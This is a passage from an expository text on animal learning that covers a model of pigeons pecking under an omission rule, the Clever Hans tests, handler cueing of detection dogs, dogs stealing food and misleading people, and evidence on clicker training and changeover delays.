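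The planning system gives each act an advantage, which is the value of that act minus the value of the best act available. Suppose a meal is worth 1. Under the omission rule, leaving the key alone brings the meal and is the best the bird can do, so its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. Pecking brings nothing, so its advantage is 0 − 1 = −1. Suppose also that the lit key has come before food often enough to have an attraction of 0.8. If w is the weight on attraction, between 0 and 1, then

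score for pecking = (1 − w) × (−1) + w × 0.8 = 1.8w − 1

score for refraining = (1 − w) × 0 = 0

Pecking has the higher score when 1.8w is greater than 1, which means when w is above about 0.56.

| Weight on attraction | Score for pecking | Score for refraining | Favored act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 | Peck |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0 | Peck |

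All four birds in the table know equally well that pecking loses the meal. They differ only in how much that knowledge counts against the pull of the light. In the model, a bird is more likely to choose the act with the higher score, though it does not always do so. The larger the gap between the scores, the more likely it is to choose the higher-scoring act.

These formulas leave the light's attraction out of the score for refraining, and the result depends heavily on that. If the 0.8 also applied to a bird that stood at the key and held back, the attraction would add the same amount to both scores, and refraining would score higher at every weight below 1. Lesaint and colleagues introduced the assumption for this task, based on experiments in which people, too, found it harder to earn a reward by withholding an action than by acting. The assumption is reasonable, but the model is meant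 to explain the omission experiments, so they can't also serve as independent evidence for the assumption.

The light's attraction starts at 0.8 but changes from trial to trial. It rises when the bird refrains, because food follows the light, and falls when the bird pecks, because no food comes. For simplicity, we can assume that the bird always chooses the action with the higher score and that each trial moves the attraction a fifth of the way toward 1 if food comes, or toward 0 if it doesn't. A bird with a weight of 0.6 then pecks only while the attraction is above 0.67. Starting at 0.8, it pecks and the attraction drops to 0.64. On the next trial it refrains and gets its grain, and the attraction climbs to 0.71, so it pecks again. In the long run, it pecks on about one trial in three.

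Neither system can control the bird's behavior permanently, because following one strengthens the other. This plausibly explains why most of the 1969 pigeons neither stopped pecking nor pecked on every trial. The simulated birds that kept pecking lost almost half of the 50 meals available in a session.

Lesaint and colleagues set the weight at 0.9 to imitate most of the 1969 birds and at 0.2 to imitate P19 and the birds of 2006. The model then reproduced both results, as well as the pigeons' preference for a harmless key. Planning assigns the same value to approaching the harmless key and the costly one, because both approaches can still end in food. But food always follows the harmless light and only sometimes follows the costly one, so the harmless light becomes more attractive. Dayan's earlier model could not reproduce this preference without further assumptions. It added a bonus, equal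 to the average reward in the session, to an act that the modelers had labeled as Pavlovian in advance, and it did not distinguish between keys.

The model's fit is limited evidence because Lesaint and colleagues chose the weights by hand to match results they already knew, and aimed only to reproduce the general pattern. They also simulated the 1969 and 2006 experiments as if the procedures had been the same. Their work shows only that differences between birds could have produced the disagreement between the experiments. A better test would measure each pigeon's preference for the light or the feeder before the omission rule starts, then check whether that preference predicts how much food the bird loses under the rule. The pigeon data also don't require a planning system. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler system that learned the value of each act by trial and error would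 have given similar results.

The model explains some of the behavior of the Brelands' pigs well. When a pig does its job, food follows the coin, so the coin should become attractive, and good performance can therefore lead to drift. The model could also explain why hungrier pigs rooted more. If hunger doubles the value of a meal, it doubles both the loss from rooting and the attraction of the coin. The weight at which rooting scores higher stays the same, but the gap between the scores doubles, so a pig that already leaned toward rooting would root more often. For the same reason, rewarding such a pig with bigger meals should not reduce its rooting.

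The timing fits less well. Most pigeons pecked the light within 40 trials, but the pigs worked properly for weeks or months. Having to bank four or five coins for a single meal would weaken the link between any one coin and food, which might slow the process, but probably not by that much on its own. Lesaint and colleagues modeled pigeons in a very simple task, and their model leaves out time altogether.

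If the account is broadly right, a trainer facing drift should change what attracts the animal instead of tightening the rule. The harmless key is one way. Another, based on Wasserman's dark chamber, is to use a signal with no particular location. Lesaint and colleagues propose a third, based on their model. The food tray is always in view, including during the long stretches without food, and they assume this makes it less attractive than the light. They predict that closing a door over the tray between trials would make it more attractive when the door opened. The pigeon should then spend the wait at the tray, where it can peck without losing food.

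## Animals that read or change their handlers

In the pigeon experiments, a machine lit the key and delivered the grain. A dog or a dolphin usually gets both its signals and its food from a person, who leans, glances around, gets tired of noise and can change the rule halfway through a session. The animal can learn about the person's behavior too, and people tend to call the result manipulation.

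An animal can follow its handler's cues, shape the handler's behavior, or deceive the handler. Following a cue, such as a glance at the right crate, takes no more understanding than a rat needs to press a lever when a lamp is lit. A dog shapes its owner's behavior when its whining makes the owner quicker to hand over food, even if neither of them notices. Deception is more demanding, because the animal has to act on what the person can see or is likely to do, and gain from the person's mistake.

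### The horse that watched heads

In 1904 a Berlin horse named Hans drew crowds by tapping out answers to questions with his forefoot. He appeared to add, read, spell, recognize musical notes and know the calendar. Several people besides his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, could get correct answers from him, which made simple fraud unlikely. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the tests that explained the horse's success.

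Pfungst asked Hans each kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. In the second case, he tested numerals by showing Hans a card that no person could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
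|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst attributed the few correct answers in the last column to chance. In the calendar tests, however, Hans gave the correct day of the week for 4 of 14 dates while his keeper, who knew those days, stood nearby. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, the keeper didn't know the answers and Hans got them wrong. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer is therefore not enough if someone else within view does.

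Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he merely thought. As evidence, he offered 20 tests in which the horse's ears were covered or von Osten's own nose and mouth were closed, and 95% of the answers were wrong. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans got some answers right with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did equally well when Pfungst didn't think the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. In the failed tests Hans had always tapped too many times, as he would if von Osten expected him to fail and didn't signal him to stop.

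To test whether the signal was visible, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and stood where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans strained at his lines to see him, so Pfungst separated out the doubtful tests, in which the horse might have seen him. Hans answered only 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had given a less clear result, with 24% correct in 25 unseen tests and 72% correct in 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which put Hans's score without seeing the questioner at just over half, and a newspaper reported that he could answer in blinders.

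The signal was a head movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up very slightly and he stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues timed the two movements with stopwatches and estimated that Hans reacted in about 0.3 seconds. The timings for von Osten were unconvincing at first, because his movements were the smallest and the observers often saw them too late.

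Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests, whether or not Pfungst had asked anything. If he told Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans followed the head jerk reliably from up to three and a half meters away, but beyond four and a half he got nothing right. Thrusting a hand into a pocket full of carrots had no effect. Pfungst found that a person could turn around and still stop Hans from tapping, so a handler who wore a mask would still give the cue. A trainers' journal article, *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, states instead that Hans had to see the questioner's face.

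Von Osten meant to reward arithmetic, but he actually rewarded the right number of taps, which Hans could produce by watching heads at least as well as he could have by arithmetic. Hans's method was therefore an exploit as well as a case of following cues. The evidence comes from one horse, but it is unusually complete because Pfungst first removed the signal and then showed that the signal worked even when no one asked a question.

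### Dogs that find what their handlers expect

Dogs are obvious candidates for the same effect. According to the review *Popperian Dogs*, they constantly monitor people, especially their caregivers, and are sensitive to human attention from puppyhood in a way that wolves are not. A drug-detection police dog works with a handler who often suspects where the drugs are.

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested 18 teams of dogs and handlers that agencies had certified to find drugs, explosives or both. They used four rooms in a church, chosen because it had probably never held either. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the scent in two of the rooms. But no room contained any target scent. One room had a paper marker, one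 had hidden decoys (sausages and tennis balls) to attract the dogs, one had a marker at a decoy, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time. When a dog finds a scent, it gives a trained signal called an alert, such as sitting or barking. An observer who did not know how the rooms differed recorded where each handler reported an alert.

All 225 alerts were errors. According to a breakdown by the trade site AviationPros, only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert. Each room was searched 36 times. Handlers reported alerts at the paper in 32 searches when it stood alone and in 30 when it marked a decoy, but they reported alerts at unmarked decoys in only 17. The paper meant nothing to the dogs, so the handlers' beliefs must have influenced where the alerts occurred.

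The study provides less evidence of how many false alerts those beliefs caused. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four conditions. Of the 225 alerts, 79 were at the papers or unmarked decoys and 146 were elsewhere. Because the handlers had been told to expect scents in every room, their expectations may have caused some of those 146 as well. But no handlers in the study believed that a room was empty, so it can't separate the effect of expecting a scent from the teams' ordinary rate of error.

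It is also unclear whether the dog or the handler made the error. A handler who slows down beside the red paper may cause the dog to sit, or the dog may only sniff there briefly and the handler may call that an alert. Lit and colleagues recorded what the handlers reported but did not film the teams, so their results fit both possibilities. Lit, who had handled detection dogs, told UC Davis that a replication should include video.

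Handlers sometimes cue their dogs to alert, and sometimes report an alert when the dog hasn't given its trained signal. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, cite an experiment in which dogs tracked people from scent on bomb fragments. Two dogs alerted to the wrong person, and after watching the video the researchers concluded that the handlers had cued them. Papet, who had trained and tested detection teams, saw handlers give cues by tightening the leash, circling back to a spot, staring at it or reaching for the reward too soon. In a Nebraska court case, a trooper said that his dog Robbie had alerted by sniffing more intensely, which perhaps only someone who knew Robbie would recognize. Robbie was trained to signal by scratching, which he hadn't done, and the court excluded the evidence.

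Dog trainers criticized the church study. Mark Rispoli of the California Narcotic and Explosive Canine Association told a reporter for *Study: Police K-9s Can be Misled by Handlers* (2011) that it was "worthless" because the teams "couldn't possibly win." But a team could succeed by reporting nothing, and one of the 18 apparently did so in all eight of its searches. Many handlers also felt the researchers had tricked them. Lit called the paper "a real career-ender," according to NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017), and handlers refused to work with her on further research.

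Ensminger and Papet raised a more serious objection, that odor could have lingered in the rooms. To keep up the pretense, an experimenter had briefly set down containers of real marijuana and gunpowder in each room. The canvas bag held about 170 grams of gunpowder, while many trainers use one to ten. The researchers ran no searches in rooms where the containers had never been. Lit and colleagues answered that no dog alerted around the doors where the containers had stood. Lingering odor might explain some of the scattered alerts, but not the cluster at the red paper, unless the paper had picked up the odor too.

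Ensminger and Papet also argued that the handlers' situation was unusual because it resembled a search in which police have watched a suspect put drugs in a car, whereas an officer at a traffic stop often has only a hunch. This is a fair reason to expect a smaller effect at traffic stops. However, Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that they alert about 99% of the time because "we already know what's in the car." If he is right, strong expectations are common at traffic stops too.

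Two later tests found less evidence that handlers' beliefs cause false alerts. A dog-sport blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), describes a study in which handlers' beliefs seemed to increase false alerts, but not by a statistically significant amount. That is weak evidence against an effect unless the study was large enough to detect one.

The other test used 20 professional teams and 39 teams that do scent detection as a sport. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, had each team search three areas, the third of which was empty. They told half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets in all, and didn't tell the rest how many there were. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number of targets made no significant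 difference. Eight of the informed sport handlers had found both targets before they reached the third area, so they could infer that it was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

This is consistent with the church study, because these handlers had learned how many scents there were but not where to look, so they had no particular spot to lead the dog to. The instructions may not have changed what the handlers expected, either. In a survey afterward, the two groups reported similar expectations about the third area. Many teams had also missed an earlier target, so they might have thought there was still one to find.

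In the filmed searches, handlers also made the opposite mistake. When a team missed a target, the dog had usually sniffed at it longer than at a comparable spot, by about 3 seconds for sport dogs and nearly 10 for professional ones. The dogs had noticed something but hadn't signaled clearly enough for the handlers to call it.

A handler can also make a dog look better than it is by leading it to a target, and a check for false alerts alone would miss this. In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula of Vipera berus*, a dog searched for the winter shelters of adders and found both sites that the researchers had confirmed with radio tags. They accepted only one find as valid, because at the other site the handler, who knew the area from earlier surveys, had unintentionally directed the dog to the shelter.

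### Feeding the dog to stop the noise

In shaping, the person's behavior changes as well as the animal's, whereas a handler can give cues for years without changing much. For example, a dog that gets a piece of chicken when it whines at the table will whine more. The whining stops when the owner hands over the chicken, so the owner gives in more readily next time. Behaviorists call the effect on the owner negative reinforcement, which means that an act becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant.

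An observer could measure both halves of this loop with the subtraction used earlier for contingency strength. Suppose the dog whines in 60 of 100 recorded minutes of family dinners and is quiet in the other 40 (the numbers are invented).

| Whose behavior | Outcome that rewards it | Chance of the outcome after the act | Chance without the act | Contingency strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog whines | It gets food | 20 of 60 minutes (0.33) | 2 of 40 minutes (0.05) | 0.28 |
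| The owner feeds the whining dog | It is quiet in the next minute | 18 of 20 minutes (0.90) | 8 of 40 minutes (0.20) | 0.70 |

The owner gives in to the whining only a third of the time and may feel strict. But the dog stops whining nearly every time the owner feeds it, so it reinforces the owner more consistently than the owner reinforces it. Occasional feeding is also enough to keep the dog whining, much as Skinner's rats kept pressing the lever when he rewarded only one press a minute.

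A table like this shows that the owner has something to learn, but not that the owner has learned it. To show learning, an observer would need to see the owner feed the dog more often because feeding produced quiet. One test would be to play people a recording of a whining dog that stopped whenever they pressed a button to deliver food. For a second group, the recording would stop at the same times whatever they did. If the first group came to deliver more food than the second, the silence must have reinforced their button-pressing.

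Skinner thought that scientists were in the owner's position. In his 1956 account of his career, he wrote that his kind of research modified the experimenter more thoroughly than any other organism. His own apparatus had developed this way, through changes that either saved him work or gave him a more orderly record. He began with an eight-foot runway for measuring the force of a rat's steps, got tired of carrying the rat back to the start, and added an alley so that it could return by itself. The rats then dawdled after eating. When Skinner timed the delays and found a pattern in them, he forgot about the footsteps. He next made the runway tilt so that the rat delivered its own food. He wound a string around a leftover spindle on the food disc to record the rat's progress as a curve, and eventually he replaced the runway with a lever.

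This is good evidence that the rats' behavior shaped Skinner's, if we accept his recollection. But it is less like begging than the cartoon of the boastful rat suggests. The whining dog gets more chicken when its owner's behavior changes, whereas a rat gained nothing from a better graph. Eventually, a machine also delivered the food under a rule Skinner had set in advance, so a rat could not get extra pellets by making him impatient.

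Police dogs and their handlers come closer to training each other. A dog typically gets a toy or food for an alert that its handler accepts. The handler gets to search the car, because an alert by a certified drug dog gives police that right in most American states. Andy Falco, a former handler who testifies for defense attorneys, told NPR that departments care about how much money they seize after alerts. He thought that handlers cue their dogs subconsciously at first, and implied that some later stop trying to avoid it. If handlers reward alerts before anyone has checked the car, dog and handler could reinforce each other for alerts on cars that contain no drugs.

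Falco has a stake in the argument, and he gave no figures. Records of every alert, including those where no drugs were found, would help to test it, though some handlers object that a dog may smell drugs that are no longer in the car. An Arizona trial court, quoted by Ensminger and Papet, answered that if virtually every car carries drugs or their smell, it is hard to see why the police need a dog.

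DeChant and colleagues recorded the behavior of both handlers and dogs within single searches. Sport handlers who didn't know the number of targets searched the empty area for about 69 seconds longer than informed handlers, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Some of those looks may have been appeals for help, but the dogs also had roughly twice as long to look. On average, sport dogs gave false alerts about 20 seconds later in a search than correct ones. The researchers suggested that a dog that has found nothing for a while may give an alert to try to get its reward.

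If the handler accepts such an alert, the dog gets food for finding nothing and the handler gets to stop searching a tedious room, so each would be shaping the other's behavior. In the experiment, however, the researcher told handlers at once whether an alert was correct, which would have tended to break this loop. Finding out whether dogs and handlers train each other this way would require following the same teams over months of work without that correction.

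### Stealing when nobody is looking

A dog can beg or follow cues without considering what the person knows. To test whether dogs can consider this, researchers have mostly forbidden them to take a piece of food and then changed what the person can see.

In a 2003 experiment, Josep Call, Juliane Kaminski and their colleagues forbade dogs to take food, then either watched them or stopped watching, for example by turning their backs, closing their eyes or leaving the room. The dogs took less food and approached it less directly when a person was watching. They may simply have learned to treat an attentive face as a signal that taking food will lead to trouble, since owners usually scold dogs while facing them with their eyes open. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because pet dogs have had years to learn it.

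Apparently, only a real person's face makes a dog hesitate to steal food. In *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* (Neilands, Hassall and colleagues, 2020), dogs took equally long to steal food in front of pictures of eyes and pictures of flowers. This rules out the idea that any eye-like shape makes a dog hesitate. Past scolding could still explain why dogs hesitate in front of people, because only people have scolded them.

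The review *Canine perspective-taking* describes a later experiment by Kaminski and two colleagues, in which dogs stole much more food in a dark room than when one spotlight lit the person and another lit the food. The review points out that this result alone is not very interesting. A dog in the dark can't see the person either, and might steal simply because the signal for trouble has disappeared.

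The researchers therefore also lit only the person or only the food. Only light on the food made a difference, so the dogs weren't just responding to the sight of a human. They weren't avoiding bright food either, because they took lit food faster when they were alone. A dog could still have learned at home that taking food from a bright spot leads to trouble when someone is in the room. That habit would be fairly specific, but dogs have many chances to learn it in kitchens.

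Barriers avoid some of the problems with light. In a test by Heberlein and colleagues, also described in *Canine perspective-taking*, dogs chose between two pieces of forbidden food, one behind an opaque barrier and one behind a transparent barrier. The dog could see both pieces, but its owner could see only the one behind the transparent barrier. Overall, the dogs tended to steal the piece their owner couldn't see first. But this preference appeared only in breeds developed to work independently, such as hounds and sled dogs, and not in cooperative breeds, such as shepherds and retrievers.

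A dog might also take food from behind a screen just because it likes sheltered places. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*, terriers favored food behind an opaque screen even when the experimenter had left the room. The researchers suspected that breeding for underground hunting had made terriers like enclosed spaces. Dogs in general did not prefer to steal first from the place the experimenter couldn't see. They were slower to steal when she was present, whichever piece they took, so they were wary of her but gave no sign of having worked out what she could see.

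*Canine perspective taking: Anticipating the behavior of an unseen human* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Dogs first explored a place with two plates. From one of them, they could see and hear an experimenter chopping carrots. Later they heard chopping without seeing anyone, and 28 of 36 went first to the plate that would have been out of her sight. Dogs that heard street noise instead had no such preference. The plate most dogs chose after hearing chopping was closer to the sound, so they were not simply keeping away from it.

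This experiment comes closer to showing that dogs anticipate what a person will do, since no person was in view to serve as a cue. But during the exploration phase, the dogs had learned to associate one plate with the sight of the experimenter and the sound of chopping, so the sound could have made them avoid that plate even if they didn't consider what she could see. The researchers acknowledged that the dogs might have been trying to avoid seeing her. A stronger test would change the view after the dogs had explored, for instance by putting a new screen in front of the experimenter, and check whether they switched plates on the first trial.

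The experiments show that dogs reliably steal more when a person isn't paying attention to them. It is still unclear whether dogs can work out what a person sees in an unfamiliar arrangement. The same doubt applies to Kelly the dolphin, who hid her finds only when no other dolphin was close by.

### Leading a rival to the wrong box

In a 2017 experiment with 27 dogs, Marianne Heberlein and two colleagues tested whether dogs would mislead a person, which goes further than concealing an act by stealing out of sight. Each dog learned that one partner always gave it the food she found and that another always kept it. The dog could then lead one of the partners to one of three boxes, which held a favorite food, a less attractive food or nothing. Afterward, it could lead its owner to a box, and the owner always handed over the contents. A dog that led the selfish partner to a box without the favorite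 food could therefore still get that food from its owner.

On the first day of testing, the dogs led the generous partner to the favorite food more often than the selfish one. On the second day, they led the selfish partner to the favorite food less often than chance would predict, and to the empty box more often than the generous partner. The researchers interpreted this as tactical deception.

On the second day, the dogs did not seem to choose among the boxes at random, as they would have if they had merely lost interest in helping the selfish partner. Ordinary reinforcement is harder to rule out. A dog lost its favorite food whenever it led the selfish partner to it, but if it led her elsewhere, the food was still there for the owner to give it a little later. A dog could learn from these outcomes to avoid one box when with one person, and gradual learning would produce the change seen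 between the two days. The delay before the owner's turn makes such learning slower but not impossible.

The dogs misled the selfish partner in the sense that they led her to the wrong box and profited from it. To show that they understood the effect on her, an experimenter would have to test them in a situation that past rewards couldn't have prepared them for. For example, the selfish partner might watch through a window while someone filled the boxes. A dog that understood what she knew would have no reason to lead her to the empty box, but a dog relying on habit would probably do so anyway.

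## Training practices and the evidence for them

A trainer whose dog leads people to the wrong box can correct the problem without deciding what the dog understands, but needs to know whether to change the reward or the rule for earning it. Behavior analysts argued about this in the 1980s. In "The Negative Side Effects of Reward" (1983), the psychologists Balsam and Bondy warned that reward, like punishment, has harmful by-products. Epstein replied in "The Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement" (1985) that badly designed rules were to blame.

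According to Epstein, Balsam and Bondy reasoned that reward and punishment have symmetrical effects, so reward should have bad side effects, such as aggression, because punishment does. Epstein thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion. If reward is the opposite of punishment, and animals flee from whoever punishes them, they should approach whoever rewards them, which they often do.

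Balsam and Bondy's examples are harder to dismiss. In one, there are too few rewards to go around, so a person can gain by stopping others from earning theirs. Epstein imagined a classroom where children earn scarce tokens for staying in their seats, and said that two rules were operating at once, since the teacher rewarded sitting still but the scarcity meant children could also gain by inciting their neighbors to misbehave. In another example, rats that get food at fixed intervals drink far too much water between meals. Epstein blamed the gaps between meals, not the food. This reply is weaker, because giving food once a minute also means withholding it for the rest of the minute.

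Epstein also granted that a reward can bring out behavior as well as strengthen it, and that this can interfere with training, but he considered it "at best a complication." It was probably the main problem for the Brelands' pigs, which rooted their coins even though the rule for earning food was sound. Epstein's diagnosis therefore applies to exploits, which a better rule can stop, and Balsam and Bondy's warning applies to drift like the pigs'.

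### Closing the loopholes in a rule

Balsam and Bondy told a story, probably invented, about a Dr. B., who praised some of a quiet student's comments, and the student ended up talking far too much. Epstein judged that Dr. B. "knew how to reinforce but not how to shape." He had rewarded talking, but presumably wanted good comments at suitable moments.

Trainers can narrow a rule by specifying the form of the response. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, did this with 28 young Labradors that were learning to find an odor in a row of five boxes. By the end of training, a dog had three seconds after sniffing the right box to sit within 60 centimeters of it and turn its head toward it, and then had to hold that position for two seconds. A rule like this would have excluded the flying kick of the pigeon S19, but it also gives the observer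 more to judge. When a second person scored some of the videos, the two scorers agreed closely on whether a dog had found the odor, and less closely on whether it had held its position long enough.

A rule can instead specify the result. Kelly's trainers could have rewarded her by the weight of the litter, so that tearing a sheet of paper into ten scraps gained her no extra fish. But a wet towel would then have brought her far more fish than a pacifier, even if the pacifier was more dangerous to a dolphin that swallowed it. Rewarding quality is also difficult, because the trainer has to define quality and judge it before the fish is due. The case for both rules is based on arithmetic and trainers' experience.

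It also helps to work out what an animal gets when it makes a mistake. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021) taught shelter puppies to sit for longer and longer. A puppy that sat long enough got a piece of hot dog, and then the trainer threw a treat to the other end of the pen to make it get up for the next trial. A puppy that got up too soon missed the hot dog but still got the thrown treat.

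Suppose a puppy needs five seconds (an invented figure) to fetch the treat and come back. Sitting for the full ten seconds required earns two pieces of food every 15 seconds, or eight a minute. Getting up after one second earns one piece every six seconds, or ten a minute. Two failures in a row also made the next required sit three seconds shorter. The rule therefore rewarded getting up early, except for a puppy that strongly preferred hot dog, which would still do better to sit.

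People find some loopholes only when they examine more than the animals' scores. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes medical detection dogs that worked with urine samples. When the dogs' performance dropped sharply, Guest and colleagues investigated and found that some samples had had a test strip dipped in them and others had not, and that this difference had helped the dogs during their early training. The dogs had apparently earned rewards partly for recognizing how people had handled the urine.

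The evidence for looking closely consists of cases like this one, S19 and the dolphin Spock. But loopholes that nobody notices are never published, so these cases can't show how often people look closely and still miss one.

### Does a click help?

Delay makes accidental reinforcement more likely, because food that arrives three seconds after the right act may closely follow a different one. A marker, such as a click, is supposed to solve this problem. *How clicker training works* (2016) distinguishes three ways it might work. The click could become a reward through pairing with food, show the animal which behavior earned the food, or bridge the wait until the food comes. The review concludes from laboratory studies that the click probably acts as a reward and may also mark the behavior and bridge the delay.

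In the laboratory, a signal can greatly speed learning when food is delayed. In an experiment cited in *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020), rats got food five seconds after a correct choice. Those that received an immediate signal learned the task in about 20 trials, while those without one needed a median of 580.

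Comparisons under ordinary training conditions are much less favorable to the click. *Function matters* reviews five studies of whether adding a click to food improved training, and four found no benefit. In the fifth, the animals also heard a tone after each mistake, which could explain why they did better. According to the review, however, the animals in these studies mostly learned simple acts and got the food quickly, so a click had little to add.

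In *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed-breed shelter puppies (Canis familiaris)*, Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020) taught 30 puppies to stay. According to Gilchrist and colleagues, the puppies that got food alone progressed significantly further than those that got a click and food. Another set of puppies learned to wave about equally well with food alone, a click and food, or a spoken word and food.

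Gilchrist and colleagues compared the same three methods in larger experiments. In the first, 89 puppies learned to sit. Those that got food alone sat for significantly longer than those that heard the made-up word "chee" before their food. The clicker group came between them and did not differ significantly from either. In the second, 75 puppies learned to touch a cone while the trainer stood farther and farther away, up to almost six meters. The groups did not differ significantly, even though a click should be most useful at a distance. In the third, 90 puppies had to touch particular blocks in a row of five, and again there was no significant difference. The experiments had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit but could easily have missed a small one.

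*What's in a Click?*, a review by Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), does not necessarily contradict these results, although it reports a medium-sized effect of clicker training. That figure comes from six studies of 23 animals in all, and it compares training with a click and food to no training at all. It therefore shows that the combination works, but not whether the click contributed anything.

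The best evidence for the click comes from the Labradors. Lazarowski and colleagues rewarded all 28 dogs with a ball and a game, and half also heard a click first. The click came about one second after a correct response, and the ball came after three to four seconds in both groups. The groups learned equally fast until the final stage, when the dogs worked off leash and the trainer had to stand about 2.5 meters away. At that stage, the clicker dogs needed an average of 36 trials and the others needed 68. All the dogs then took a ten-trial test.

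| Measure | Click and ball | Ball only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odor | 94% | 98% |
| Gave a false alert | 7% | 7% |
| Turned head toward the right box | 92% | 69% |
| Average distance from the box | 43 cm | 53 cm |

The click significantly improved the dogs' head position and distance when they alerted, but the difference in finding the odor was not statistically significant. The trainers saw why the alerts differed when some of the dogs that got only the ball began to look back at the trainer or back away from the box, ready to catch it, and one began lifting a paw. Without the click, dogs were rewarded for whatever they were doing when the ball arrived. These observations are informal, but they illustrate accidental reinforcement and how a marker can reduce it.

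One experienced trainer taught all the dogs and knew which group each belonged to, so the trainer's expectations could have affected the results. Five of the ball-only dogs ran out of sessions before they met the final standard, while every clicker dog met it. Giving those five more sessions would have widened the gap in training time but might have narrowed the gap on the test.

Delay alone doesn't explain why the Labradors benefited and the puppies did not, since the puppies in the sitting experiment also waited about three seconds for their food. But once a puppy had sat for long enough, it didn't matter which way it was facing. The trainer's reach for the hot dog may also have already served as a marker for the puppies. The click is probably worth using when the exact posture matters and the trainer can't deliver the reward before the animal moves.

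It is less clear whether a click works better than a word. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues taught 20 miniature piglets to fetch objects, using a click for half and the words "very good" for the rest. The clicker group needed fewer repetitions, mainly at the harder steps, such as picking up an object and turning around with it. But when the piglets later had to choose between an object that had earned food and a new one, the voice group chose correctly more often. No group was trained with food alone, so the click may have helped with fetching or the words may have hindered it. The piglets had also heard people talk since their first week of life, and saying "very good" takes longer than clicking, so familiarity or timing may have affected the results.

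Some trainers also click without giving food every time. When Lazarowski and colleagues withheld the ball for ten trials, the clicker dogs still heard clicks and found the odor 98% of the time, compared with 85% for the other dogs. The click may have become rewarding, or the session may have seemed more like normal training to the dogs that still heard it. Ten trials are too few to show that a trainer can keep doing this. *Clicker training for dogs* (Vetmeduni Vienna, 2020) found that rewarding dogs after only some clicks harmed their welfare, which is a good reason to follow a click with food.

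### Separating the mistake from the reward

A dog that noses the wrong crate and then the right one gets its biscuit shortly after both acts, so it may learn to visit both. A marker such as a click doesn't fully solve this, because it also comes soon after the mistake. A changeover delay withholds food briefly after the animal switches from one response to another.

Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement*, tested three pigeons that could peck either of two keys. Each key had its own schedule, which made food available at irregular times and held it until the next peck on that key. This rewards switching between keys. Suppose food becomes available on each key at random, once every three minutes on average. A pigeon's first peck on a key after ten seconds away has about a 5.4% chance of producing food. If it instead pecks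 its current key again half a second after the last peck, the chance is about 0.3%.

Herrnstein therefore made food unavailable for 1.5 seconds after each switch. If the pigeon switched again within that time, the delay started over, so the bird had to peck the same key at least twice to get any food. Under this rule, each key's share of the pecks came within about 8% of its share of the food. Without the delay, two of the pigeons got about two-thirds of their food from one key but made only 50% and 56% of their pecks there.

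The delay also greatly reduced switching. Herrnstein suggested that switching was "a third operant," alongside pecking left and pecking right, and that it declined because a switch no longer led directly to food. Practice may explain some of the closer match between pecks and food, because on the unequal schedule the two birds had 18 and 16 sessions without the delay, then 43 and 45 with it. Practice is less likely to explain the drop in switching, because Herrnstein later removed the delay, and overall both birds still switched much more without it.

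Herrnstein's pigeons gained by switching, but Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, tested people who gained nothing by it. They could press two buttons, one that produced a reward about every 30 seconds and one that never did. Many kept pressing the useless button, which Catania and Cutts attributed to the rewarded presses on the other button that often came soon afterward. A changeover delay reduced or eliminated the useless presses.

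Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt that accidental reinforcement kept those presses going. They suggest that rewarding one act can also produce similar acts. The effect of the delay counts against this, because pressing the first button was still rewarded and should have continued to produce presses on the second. But the delay also gave people a reason to stop, since each useless press postponed their next chance of a reward. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but a trainer who only wants to stop the useless act can use the delay either way.

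The experiment in which puppies touched blocks shows where a trainer might need a short wait after errors. A puppy could touch any number of wrong blocks and still get its hot dog as soon as it touched a right one. If it ran its nose along the whole row, it always got fed, often just after several mistakes. This habit could hold the puppy back even as it earned food, because it needed four correct touches in a row to advance. A two-second wait after each wrong touch would have made the habit less rewarding.

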